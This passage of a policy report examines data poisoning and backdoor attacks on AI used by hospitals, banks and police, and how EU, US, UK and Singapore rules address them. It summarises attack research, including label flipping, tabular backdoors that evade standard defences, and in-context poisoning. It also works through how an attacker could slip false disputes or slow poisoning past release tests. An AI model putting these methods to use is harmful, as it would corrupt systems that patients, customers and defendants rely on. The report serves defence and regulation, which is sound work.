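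The limits are tighter **between American hospitals**. One hospital can generally share identifiable records with another for quality or fraud checks only if both have a relationship with the patient. Hospitals can share data freely after removing everything that identifies patients, but the standard method also removes exact dates and most locations, which an investigator would need to spot coordinated visits. HIPAA also allows hospitals to share a limited data set, which leaves out names but may keep dates and towns, for research or healthcare operations if they sign an agreement on its use.

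In the EU, a hospital needs one legal ground for using personal data and another for using health data. Abtahi and colleagues suggest "legitimate interests" for the first, but public authorities can't rely on that ground when carrying out their official tasks, and many European hospitals are public. For the second, they point to the public health exception, which covers the quality and safety of healthcare and medical devices. That exception applies only where EU or national law provides for it and protects patients' rights. Legislators could include the necessary provisions in a rule against data poisoning.

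The paper also cites Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. This is a weaker obstacle, because software that picks out similar records for an employee to read does not decide anything about a patient, as long as the hospital doesn't refuse treatment because of the result.

Article 4a, introduced by the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, comes close to giving hospitals the permission they need. It lets providers and deployers use health data to find and correct bias when strictly necessary. Poisoning that harms one group of patients looks like bias, so checking for bias might reveal it. But Article 4a does not mention poisoning, and it forbids giving other parties access to the data, so hospitals cannot use it to compare records with each other. It also requires providers and deployers to delete the data once they have corrected the bias,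 so a company might destroy evidence of an attack it had mistaken for an honest error. Legislators could add a similar permission for detecting poisoning and allow the data to be kept for longer.

Many controls against data poisoning do not require hospitals to compare or share patient records. Checking a sample of each labeller's work compares labellers with one another, and searching a model for backdoor triggers needs no patient records. Hospitals that share a model can also run the same tests and exchange error rates instead of patient files.

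### Recommendations for testing and governance

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to consider compulsory tests of medical AI against attacks, including poisoning, before sale and during use, but they do not propose a pass mark. They also ask for official guidance on how to watch for signs of poisoning and report suspected tampering. Under their proposals, hospitals would introduce new models in stages, plan their response to an attack and give staff compulsory security training at regular intervals. The amended AI Act is less strict about staff training. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

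Researchers warn that a model a hospital builds itself is not necessarily safer than one it buys. Employees can still alter the training data, the hospital will probably start from a model someone else pre-trained, and it usually has fewer security specialists than a large supplier.

Some of the recommendations concern federated learning, a way for hospitals to train a model together without sharing patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, who combines them. This protects privacy, but the coordinator can't inspect the data behind a suspicious change.

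One defence is to combine the changes so that unusual ones have less effect, for example by taking the median instead of the average. If one hospital out of 50 sends an extreme value, the average may shift a lot while the median hardly moves. Abtahi and colleagues call this kind of method the primary defence for federated learning. They want the European Commission to require it in the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data whose detailed rules are due by March 2027. Yet their review found such methods inadequate against skilled attackers, who keep their changes within the normal range. The Commission could reasonably require the method as a minimum, but should also make each hospital keep signed records of its data and the changes it sends.

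### What the US Food and Drug Administration demands

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much diagnostic software. Its power over their security has two binding sources. One is a law requiring companies to include specific cybersecurity information when they apply to sell a "cyber device". According to the trade magazine 24x7, these devices generally contain software, connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

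The other source is the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers. A revised version took effect on 2 February 2026, as 24x7 reported, and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device makers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), software developers may need processes for managing and validating cybersecurity to meet the standard. Neither the law on cyber devices nor ISO 13485 mentions data poisoning.

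The FDA gives more detail in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which recommends what companies should put in their applications. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding. The FDA named poisoning in separate draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. The draft describes it as deliberately injecting "inauthentic or maliciously modified data", according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. That wording, like ETSI's, does not cover an attacker who deletes records.

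In practice, companies may have less choice than the word "guidance" suggests. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI, including some about data poisoning. The FDA has put such questions even to makers of devices with a single USB port and no internet connection. This makes sense because keeping a scan reader offline does not remove a backdoor it learned in training.

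A company that can't answer these questions risks delaying the sale of its product, so many companies will prepare for them. But questions from individual reviewers are a poor substitute for a published requirement. Two companies may face different questions, and a hospital buying the product can't tell which answers satisfied the FDA.

The FDA may provide more detail soon. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 financial year.

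Better guidance would still leave some hospital software uncovered. American law generally does not treat purely administrative programs as medical devices, so the FDA would probably have no authority over the security of a system that schedules operations. Abtahi and colleagues include a poisoned scheduler among their scenarios, and a biased scheduler could delay urgent surgery.

### EU device rules and the AI Act

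The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, which includes information security and validation, but it does not mention poisoning. Article 15(5) of the AI Act does, though device makers do not have to comply with it until 2 August 2028.

Industry lobbied to avoid the double set of rules. The trade association MedTech Europe wanted legislators to put the AI requirements into the existing device laws (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Makers of industrial machinery got that arrangement in the 2026 amendment. Medical device makers did not, but they may combine the AI Act's tests and documents with those they already prepare under the device rules.

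Article 9 of the Act, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 15. A provider that never tested its protection against poisoning would therefore struggle to show that it had complied. But Article 9 does not name a poisoning test, and providers choose their own metrics and thresholds.

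Hospitals that build their own devices may avoid these duties. Under certain conditions, the device rules let a hospital make a device for its own patients without an outside assessment. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if it needs such an assessment, so a scan reader built by a hospital might not count as high-risk. That gap would be unfortunate if Abtahi and colleagues are right that in-house models can be more exposed to poisoning.

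Medical device makers may also get an exemption later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and change the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. If legislators moved devices to the part of the list that now contains machinery, Article 15(5) would no longer apply to them directly. For machinery, the amendment requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the sector's own law by August 2028. Patients would need the same guarantee for medical devices.

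The Commission would also struggle to justify using its separate power to lift the data-poisoning requirement for medical devices, because the device rules contain only general duties on software security.

| Rule | Binding? | Names poisoning? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on cyber devices | Yes | No | Cybersecurity information in the application |
| US quality rules | Yes | No | Software validation and risk management |
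| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | No | Yes | Nothing, though reviewers ask about poisoning |
| EU device rules | Yes | No | Software validation, including information security |
| EU AI Act | From 2 August 2028 for devices | Yes | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate", and tests the provider chooses |

Regulators could make the testing duty more specific without new legislation. The FDA's AI guidance could describe a poisoning test, such as training copies of a model on deliberately corrupted data. Under the amendment's preamble, the European Commission should request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws. A standard for medical devices could include the same test.

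## Applying the requirements in finance

Banks have less control over their training data than hospitals do, because customers and criminals create much of it. Every card payment creates a record that a bank may later use to train a fraud model. Banks already follow detailed rules on technology and suppliers, but few of those rules address data poisoning.

### Where the labels come from

Many of the labels a fraud model learns from come from disputes. If a customer reports a payment and the bank agrees, the payment is labelled as fraud. If nobody complains, the bank usually treats it as genuine. A criminal who controls both the account and the shop that takes the money will never complain, so payments between them enter the training data labelled as genuine. Customers who dispute purchases they really made cause the opposite error.

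Credit models learn slowly because a loan can take years to repay. They also learn only from people who got a loan. If a poisoned model began rejecting good applicants from one district, the bank would have no repayment records from them to reveal the mistake.

Labels for money laundering are the hardest to check. A bank's own investigators decide which transactions to report to the authorities, and the bank seldom finds out whether they were right. A dishonest investigator could mislabel transactions for years before any evidence contradicted the labels.

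*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to affect a fraud-detection model's training, because banks process so many. It considers poisoning a less serious threat than evasion, in which criminals disguise a fraud so that a trained model misses it.

This argument works well for attacks that try to shift a whole model with ordinary payments, but disputes are much rarer. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a week and customers dispute 5,000 of them. A gang that files 250 false disputes supplies only 0.0025% of the payments but 5% of the disputes. The argument also doesn't apply to an employee or supplier who can edit the labels directly.

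### Experiments on financial data

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes a random forest trained to recognise fraudulent insurance claims. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in financial technology, flipping 5% of the training labels cut the model's recall, the share of frauds it caught, from 88% to 47%.

Khan and Abusaqer also gave a random forest 5% wrong labels, and it lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy at reading digits. Part of the difference may be that fraud is usually rare. If 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, flipping 5% of all the labels at random labels 50 frauds as honest and 4,950 honest claims as fraud. More than four in five of the claims labeled fraud would then be honest. A model that called every claim honest would still be 99% accurate on the correct labels, so a bank should measure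 recall and false alarms instead of relying on accuracy.

The insurance result comes from one dataset, and a real attacker would not choose labels at random. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested a more deliberate attack on tabular data, the rows and columns in which banks keep most of their records. They planted backdoors in four types of model trained on five datasets. The triggers worked almost every time in most of the tests, while the models stayed about as accurate as before on normal records. The attack also worked on a Google service that builds models for customers.

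Tajalli and colleagues tested four standard defences against the attack. Two never detected it, a third missed it in more than 78% of cases under the conditions least favourable to the attacker, and the fourth, which tries to repair the model, failed more than 75% of the time. Programs that look for unusual records also missed the poisoned rows. However, the attacker in these tests had full access to the training data, which a dishonest data engineer is more likely to have than a bank customer. The results therefore mainly support restricting who can change the data.

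An intruder might also replace the finished model. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studied models that read a customer's transactions in order. One to three particular entries were usually enough to trigger the hidden behaviour, and the altered model could be so similar to the original in behaviour that the swap would be very hard to notice. Comparing the model file with the original's signed hash would reveal the swap.

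Some newer models for tabular data do not need retraining because they read a set of labelled examples each time they make a prediction. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested attacks on such a model with datasets that included two on credit, and three poisoned rows were enough to change some predictions. The examples these models read probably fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of training data, so a rule for banks should cover every labelled record a model uses, whether in training or when making a prediction.

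### Credit scoring and the fraud exception

Point 5(b) of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" or establish their credit score. It exempts systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", as quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*. The point also does not cover models that score companies, which are not natural persons, or models that only detect money laundering, which do not assess anyone's ability to repay a loan.

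Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the postponement of duties for credit models until December 2027.

The exception for fraud detection is hard to apply when one system has two purposes. A lender might use a single model to spot forged applications and to judge whether honest applicants can repay. That model still evaluates creditworthiness, so the lender would be unwise to assume the exception covers all of it. Even a separate fraud model can determine who gets a loan if the lender automatically refuses everyone it flags. Someone who poisoned that model could cause honest applicants to be refused without changing their credit scores.

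EU payment law gives banks some reason to protect fraud models even without a mandatory security standard, because it generally requires them to refund payments the customer did not authorise. Customers bear most of the harm when a model wrongly blocks a payment or freezes an account, so a bank may guard more against poisoning that hides fraud than against poisoning that causes false alarms.

### Rules on banks' technology and models

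The main binding protection for a fraud model in the EU is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers all their information technology, so it applies to fraud models despite the exception in the AI Act. Banks must identify their important systems and data, protect the data's integrity, and record, test and approve changes to their systems. They must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. The weekly release of a retrained fraud model is a change to such a system, so the bank already needs a procedure for it.

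DORA's strictest rules cover suppliers. A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, and a contract that supports a critical or important function must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier. If the bank buys its fraud model, it could use that right to ask who labelled the training data. But DORA does not mention data poisoning or require a history of each training record. A bank could pass a conventional security test, in which specialists try to break into its network, without anyone checking whether 250 false disputes had changed its model.

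In April, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the less demanding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that they assess the quality of their data, have independent experts challenge each model, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. These steps could expose crude poisoning but might miss a backdoor, and the guidance does not mention poisoning or provenance.

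The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold a model's code or data, but still considers it sound practice for banks to understand the data behind the model. It also lets banks choose how often to validate a model, so a bank that retrains weekly has to decide whether each version needs a full review.

Bank examiners have limited power to require any of this. The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking, so they might intervene after serious losses but find it harder to demand better records beforehand. The guidance covers ordinary fraud and credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) expects the regulators to ask the industry for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents.

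New York State has firmer rules for the banks and insurers it licenses. In October 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued a letter on the cybersecurity risks of AI. The letter explained how the state's existing, binding cybersecurity regulation applies, including its requirements on access, suppliers and risk assessment, but created no new duties. Each year, firms must test their defences by simulated intrusion and certify their compliance with the regulation, and the department can examine and fine them. The regulation does not require a provenance record for training data.

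Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms must manage AI risks throughout a system's life and in proportion to the danger. Firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank in Singapore is therefore still accountable if a model from its supplier has been poisoned.

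The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) named data poisoning as a risk associated with generative AI in its 2025 proposal (Techgoondu, 2025). The proposal called for controls on data, testing, monitoring and changes to models, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. It would have given firms 12 months to prepare. Under the final timetable, the expectations on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls during a system's life not until October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a bank's failure to follow them when it assesses how risky the bank is.

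| Rules | Record of data's origin | Test for manipulation | Supplier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | Not specifically | General security tests | Required |
| US: federal model guidance | No, only data quality | No, only general validation | Recommended |
| New York: cybersecurity regulation | No | General security tests | Required |
| Singapore: AI guidelines | Data controls in the proposal | Testing in the proposal, no named poisoning test | Expected |

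Regulators could fill the gaps without a separate AI law. DORA already requires banks to test important systems, so regulators could ask banks to include a poisoning test for any model that learns from customers' transactions.

### A fraud model retrained every week

Suppose a bank retrains its card-fraud model every Sunday on the past year's payments and disputes. The people who decide disputes should not also be able to edit the training data, and neither they nor the developers should control the final test.

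| Who | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| Dispute team | The customer's claim, the evidence, the decision, who made it and any later correction |
| Data team | Each week's payments and labels, with a signed list of hashes and a note of anything left out |
| Model developers | The signed model file, its settings and the dataset it learned from |
| Independent testers | Test cases, results and the name of whoever approved the release |
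| Outside supplier, if any | The signed starting model and notice of every change |

Customers may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, so a bank should not assume that recent undisputed payments were genuine. It could add confirmed frauds to the training data at once but wait 60 days before using an undisputed payment as a genuine example. The model would then learn customers' new habits more slowly and might block more genuine payments.

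Before training, the data team checks the signatures and looks for groups of disputes that share an address, a device, a shop or an employee. A sudden cluster may be an attack, or it may come from a real theft of card numbers at one shop. An investigator should examine the cluster before anyone removes it, because deleting records of real fraud would also damage the model.

After training, the testers run the new and previous versions on a fixed test set, for example 2,000 thoroughly investigated frauds and a large sample of genuine payments. If the previous version caught 88% of the frauds, chance could move that figure by about 1.4 percentage points either way. The bank might therefore hold back any version whose detection rate is at least two points lower. A model damaged as badly as the one in the insurance experiment would fail by a wide margin.

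An attacker could stay under that limit by poisoning the model slowly. If recall fell by half a point a week, every release would pass, but after eight weeks recall would be four points lower. The testers should also compare each version with one from six months earlier. Criminals change their methods, so the testers need to add new frauds to the test set regularly while keeping the old ones.

The fixed set probably won't contain an attacker's trigger, but the week's new training records might. The testers can run both versions on those records and list the payments that the previous version would have blocked and the new one allows. Many of these differences will be corrections of the previous version's mistakes. If dozens of the payments have the same unusual combination of details, the bank should postpone the release. This check takes little extra work because it uses data the bank already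 has, but it would miss a trigger that the model learned in an earlier week, or one that appears in too few records to look deliberate.

Training on deliberately corrupted copies of the data takes longer, so the bank could do it every three months. It would then compare the number of false disputes an attack needs with the number one employee could approve alone.

The bank should decide in advance what will make it withdraw a version.

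| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model file in use does not match its signed hash | Reinstall the signed copy and look for an intruder |
| Investigators find falsified labels in the training data | Return to the last version trained before the first false label |
| Missed frauds double within a week at one type of shop | Return to the previous version while staff investigate |
| Recall falls slowly across all payments | Check for new kinds of fraud before changing versions |

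A risk officer outside the model team should be able to order the switch at any hour. The bank must also stop the Sunday retraining, or the next version will learn from the same false records. The bank should keep at least a year of weekly versions and the software needed to run them, because some disputes arrive months late.

An older version of the fraud model will not recognise the newest frauds. Until the bank has a clean replacement, it could lower the limit on unusual payments and have staff review more of them by hand, though this would inconvenience honest customers. It should also recheck the accounts that the poisoned version froze. The AI Act does not require this recheck for fraud models, so a financial regulator that wanted to protect those customers would have to require it in its own rules.

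## Applying the requirements in policing

Police officers write many of the records used to train police AI systems, and their superiors often judge them by the same records. An officer's account of a street stop may never be verified, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. A rule for policing has to deal with authorised staff who enter false data, and with secrecy that makes it hard for anyone else to discover this.

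### Police uses the AI Act covers

The Act's high-risk uses, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, include remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for a face caught on camera. They also include lie detectors, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, profiling during investigations, and estimates of a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim.

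| Police use | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Searching a database for a face from CCTV | High-risk |
| Estimating the danger to a victim of domestic violence | High-risk |
| Detecting altered photographs or forged signatures in evidence | High-risk |
| Predicting someone's crimes solely from a profile or personality traits | Banned |
| Building a face database by indiscriminately scraping the web or CCTV | Banned |
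| Live face recognition in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions such as finding a kidnap victim |
| Predicting which streets will have burglaries | Not high-risk |
| Sharpening a blurred image, or matching marks on bullets | Not high-risk |
| Any use exclusively for national security | Outside the Act |

Several of these examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation, and courts may disagree with the Commission's reading. The national security exclusion depends on what the system is used for, so a force that also uses it to police ordinary crime has to comply with the Act.

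The exceptions mean that some systems vulnerable to poisoning don't have to be protected against it. A predictive burglary map is trained directly on crime reports, which officers have sometimes falsified. An image-sharpening tool that has been poisoned could make a blurred face look more like a particular man. The police might then search for that face using a high-risk system whose own data was clean.

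### Outsiders, dishonest officers and past practice

Police data can mislead a model for quite different reasons, and a control that works against one may be useless against another.

| Problem | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider corrupts training data | An intruder swaps the names on two people's photographs | Access limits, signed hashes and tests of the model |
| An officer enters false records | An officer invents traffic stops | Comparison with evidence that officers don't control |
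| True records reflect past practice | Officers made far more arrests in one district | Limits on what a model may predict from those records |

Officers who falsify records usually want to meet a target rather than influence a model, so most are not poisoning data in the strict sense. A model trained on their records will still learn the falsehoods. The documented cases of false police data involve insiders, and a provenance record would have exposed only some of those cases.

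Irish police recorded 1,996,365 roadside breath tests on their computer system between October 2011 and December 2016. The body that calibrates the testing devices counted 1,058,157, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. An audit reportedly began after that body noticed a mismatch between the number of disposable mouthpieces ordered and the number of tests. An internal police examination later found 1,458,221 excess tests over eight years and estimated that officers had inflated between 7% and 22% of them (Irish Examiner's *‘Inescapable conclusion’ that breath-test statistics were inflated by gardaí*). A provenance record could have exposed the false entries only if it included the device's own reading, because a record of who entered each figure would not show whether the test took place.

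Connecticut state troopers log each traffic ticket in two systems, one connected to the courts and one that helps detect racial profiling. Rolling Stone's *A Trooper Issued More Than 1,000 Fake Tickets* (2023) reported on an audit that found at least 26,000 false tickets over seven years, 1,350 of them from one trooper. A later investigation for the state attributed most of the discrepancies to carelessness and poor systems. The trooper's login was genuine, so a log would have recorded his entries as normal. Comparing his entries with the court's records would reveal tickets that no driver received.

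The evidence from Washington, D.C., is more disputed. The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the committee's Republican staff, accused the police chief of undermining the accuracy of crime data. House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* disputes the case against the force. The police have since created a branch to review reports systematically, according to Newsday. A log that kept each report's original category would show if a supervisor downgraded a crime after an officer filed the report, but not if the officer chose the milder category from the start.

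Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, describe New York commanders who went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, and officers who planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest targets. Provenance checks can miss both practices, because an unfiled complaint leaves no record to check and an arrest based on planted drugs can have flawless paperwork. An inspector could compare complaints with emergency calls to find the missing crimes, but would probably need a witness or a video to expose the planted drugs.

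A provenance record is more useful after someone discovers that an officer was dishonest. If a court convicts an officer of planting evidence, the force can use provenance records to find every entry that officer created and remove it from the training data. Richardson and colleagues found that court settlements with police forces focus on reforming conduct and do little about the data that conduct produced. In nine of the 13 American jurisdictions they examined, data from periods of unlawful or biased policing was available to predictive systems.

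Chicago's list of people at risk of involvement in a shooting shows that accurate records can also be a problem. The list covered 398,684 people, and most of the factors behind their scores came from arrests, not convictions. It scored 56% of the city's Black men under 30, a group that official investigations had found the police treated unlawfully and unfairly. A provenance record would have shown a reviewer that the data consisted of arrests and which years they came from, but every entry could have been genuine. A security standard can't correct this, so legislators have to decide whether a model may use arrests as evidence of danger.

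### Secrecy and its effect on enforcement

Police have good reasons to keep parts of an AI system secret. A suspect who knew how it worked could find ways to avoid recognition, and a published list of training sources would show an attacker where to plant false data. Case files also contain the names of victims and informants. But secrecy doesn't stop a dishonest officer who already has access, and it makes it harder for defendants and other police forces to discover problems.

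The Act (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) makes several exceptions for the police. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but law enforcement entries go into a section that only the Commission and the national authority inspecting the police can read. These entries also omit the description of the system's data that is required for other high-risk systems, so an inspector who learned that a photograph collection had been poisoned could not search the database for police systems that use it.

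The US Justice Department's inventory of AI uses shows that a partly public register is possible. The 2025 edition lists 50 uses at the FBI, more than double the previous number, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. The department withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, but the public can still see many of the uses.

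Police in the EU also don't have to give suppliers sensitive operational data, which covers details that could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Suppose a force notices that its system never recognises people wearing a certain badge. If it withholds this to protect an investigation, the supplier can't repair the model, and other forces will keep using it. A rule could let the force withhold details of the case but require it to report the model's hash and the kind of failure.

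Police can start using a high-risk system without prior authorisation if there is a specific and imminent threat to life. They must request authorisation during or soon after the use, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results. The exception is reasonable when a child is missing, but the police may end up relying on a model that nobody has tested for backdoors. Discarding the results won't undo a wrongful arrest. The force should at least check the model's signature before using it and keep a copy for later testing.

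Each EU country must assign the inspection of police systems to its data protection authority or an equally independent body. This prevents a police ministry from inspecting itself. However, a data protection authority may have few staff who can search a model for triggers. If a force develops its own system, the technical documents stay on police premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them or a copy. The police must give those inspectors access immediately, but a country with only two cleared inspectors could seldom use this power.

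### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

No American federal law requires local police to protect AI training data from poisoning. The closest general rule is the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), which sets minimum security requirements for agencies that use the FBI's criminal justice data, including fingerprints and face-recognition data. It also covers their contractors, who have to sign a security addendum, so in practice companies must comply with it to sell to the police.

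| Requirement in version 6.0 | Use against poisoning | Can an agency face sanctions? |
|---|---|---|
| Check software and systems for unauthorised changes, weekly or automatically | Could reveal a swapped model file | Yes |
| Separate duties and log users' actions | Helps to trace a false entry | Yes, for the main requirements |
| Check that data entered is valid | Catches impossible values but not plausible lies | Yes |
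| Prefer suppliers that can show compliance with official standards | Could bring in evidence about the model's origin | Not until after 30 September 2027 |
| Agree on how suppliers will report a compromise | Warns police about a poisoned component | Not until after 30 September 2027 |

None of these requirements mentions data poisoning. The FBI also defines the protected information as data that its own division provides, so the requirements may not cover a city's arrest reports or photographs if they never passed through the FBI.

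The supply-chain requirements are new in version 6.0. According to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Policy & Documents*, audits will use version 5.9.5 until 31 March 2027, so a Texas police force could pass an audit before then without any agreement on reporting compromised components. Version 6.1 followed in June 2026. The changes listed in the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) concern encryption, software updates and staff training, and none is specific to AI.

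The FBI must also follow a 2025 White House memorandum that requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess the quality of its data. The memorandum doesn't bind city or state police, but the Justice Department could attach similar conditions to the grants it gives them, as Comiter proposed in 2019.

The Data Protection Act 2018 requires British police forces to keep personal data accurate and secure. They must also log when staff collect, alter, consult or erase it in automated systems. EU law on police data contains a similar duty. These logs could be the start of a provenance record, although the British Act doesn't specify what a log of an alteration must contain.

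In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the force of its own duty under equality law. Although the ruling did not concern poisoning, it gives forces a strong reason to obtain access to information about training data before they sign a contract. They could also require suppliers to follow EN 304 223, the voluntary European standard based on the British code.

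### A face-recognition model retrained by several forces

Suppose a supplier retrains its face-recognition model once a year on 200,000 custody photographs, 50,000 from each of four forces. The model learns from groups of photographs filed under the same name. At one force, a records clerk files 250 photographs under the wrong names.

Those photographs make up only 0.125% of the whole collection but 0.5% of that force's share. If the supplier checks 2,000 photographs from each force, it can expect to find about ten of the false ones in that force's sample. If accidental errors affect 0.1% of photographs, the other three samples would contain about two errors each, so the supplier should keep the forces' images separate until it has checked them. A model from another company can help find photographs that are filed under one name but seem to show different people, and a person can then examine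 them.

After training, the supplier can also train four more versions, each without one force's images, and run the same test searches on all of them. If a man appears as a match in every version except the one trained without the third force's images, an investigator should look at what that force supplied. The four extra rounds of fine-tuning are affordable. However, the comparison will miss a backdoor if the test searches don't contain its trigger.

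| Who | Records | Tests | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each force supplying images | Who took, named or moved each photograph | A sample of names against other evidence | False records, to the supplier and prosecutors |
| Supplier | Signed lists of images from each force, the starting model and every version | Trigger searches and comparisons between versions | Suspected poisoning, to every force using the model |
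| Force running a search | The image searched for, the model's hash, all candidates and their scores | The model's signature before use | Suspicious matches, to the supplier and the inspecting authority |

Under the AI Act, the supplier would be the provider, and the forces that use the model would be deployers. The Act does not clearly require forces that only contribute photographs to keep the detailed records in the table, so the supplier should write this requirement into its contract with each of them.

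A defendant identified by this system first has to learn that the police used it. The AI Act requires forces to document each search of recorded footage in the police file. It also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal effects, but national law can restrict that right. A rule should therefore require prosecutors to tell the defence whenever face recognition helped identify a suspect, even if they don't plan to present the match in court.

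The defence can challenge a match without proving that someone poisoned the model, because an untampered model also produces false matches. If the system wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million and compares each image with 100,000 photographs, about one search in ten will produce a false match. A force that ran 5,000 searches a year would get about 500. When police search recorded footage, the Act forbids them to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone. But a witness may then pick the suspect out of a line-up because the software selected someone who resembled the culprit, so the witness's identification isn't fully independent of the match.

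A defence expert could test for poisoning by repeating the search with the retrained version the police used, the version from before the retraining and another company's model. If only the retrained version selects the defendant, the court has good reason to distrust the match. If all three select him, poisoned photographs in the latest retraining are an unlikely explanation, though he may still be an innocent lookalike.

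The expert would need the original image, the full list of candidates, their scores and the model's error rates. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to detailed information about the face-recognition system that had identified him, including its error rates. A judge can protect operational secrets by having the expert work on police premises under a duty of confidentiality.

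None of this is possible if the supplier has deleted the old model. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because a trial and appeal can take years. The supplier should keep each version of the model, and the force should keep its search records, until every case that relied on them is over. If investigators later find that one version was poisoned, the force can use the hash in each case file to identify the people it arrested with that version's help, and prosecutors can inform those people's lawyers.

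## Checking compliance before a system is used

A hospital or police force that buys a high-risk system usually has to trust that somebody has already checked it. In the EU, this check is the conformity assessment, which a provider must complete before selling the system or putting it into service. A law can let providers assess themselves, or it can require an independent assessment or approval from a public authority. The AI Act uses all three methods, but most of the sensitive uses in its Annex III need only a self-assessment.

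### Who assesses which system

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including credit scoring, emergency triage and most police uses. In the eighth, biometrics, which covers face recognition, providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out these assessments.

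If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority, which inspects systems already in use, acts as the notified body. This is the closest the Act comes to government approval, but a supplier that has fully applied the standards can avoid it by choosing self-assessment. The authority may also be slow to find fault later with a model it approved.

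Products covered by Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law. The 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, applies the same rule to systems that fall under both annexes. Triage software that is also a medical device therefore follows the medical device procedure.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Provider |
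| Software that rates the reliability of evidence | Provider |
| Face recognition for a private company, standards not fully applied | Notified body |
| Face recognition for the police, standards not fully applied | Market surveillance authority |
| Face recognition, standards fully applied | Provider, if it prefers |
| Scan reader that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Notified body for medical devices |

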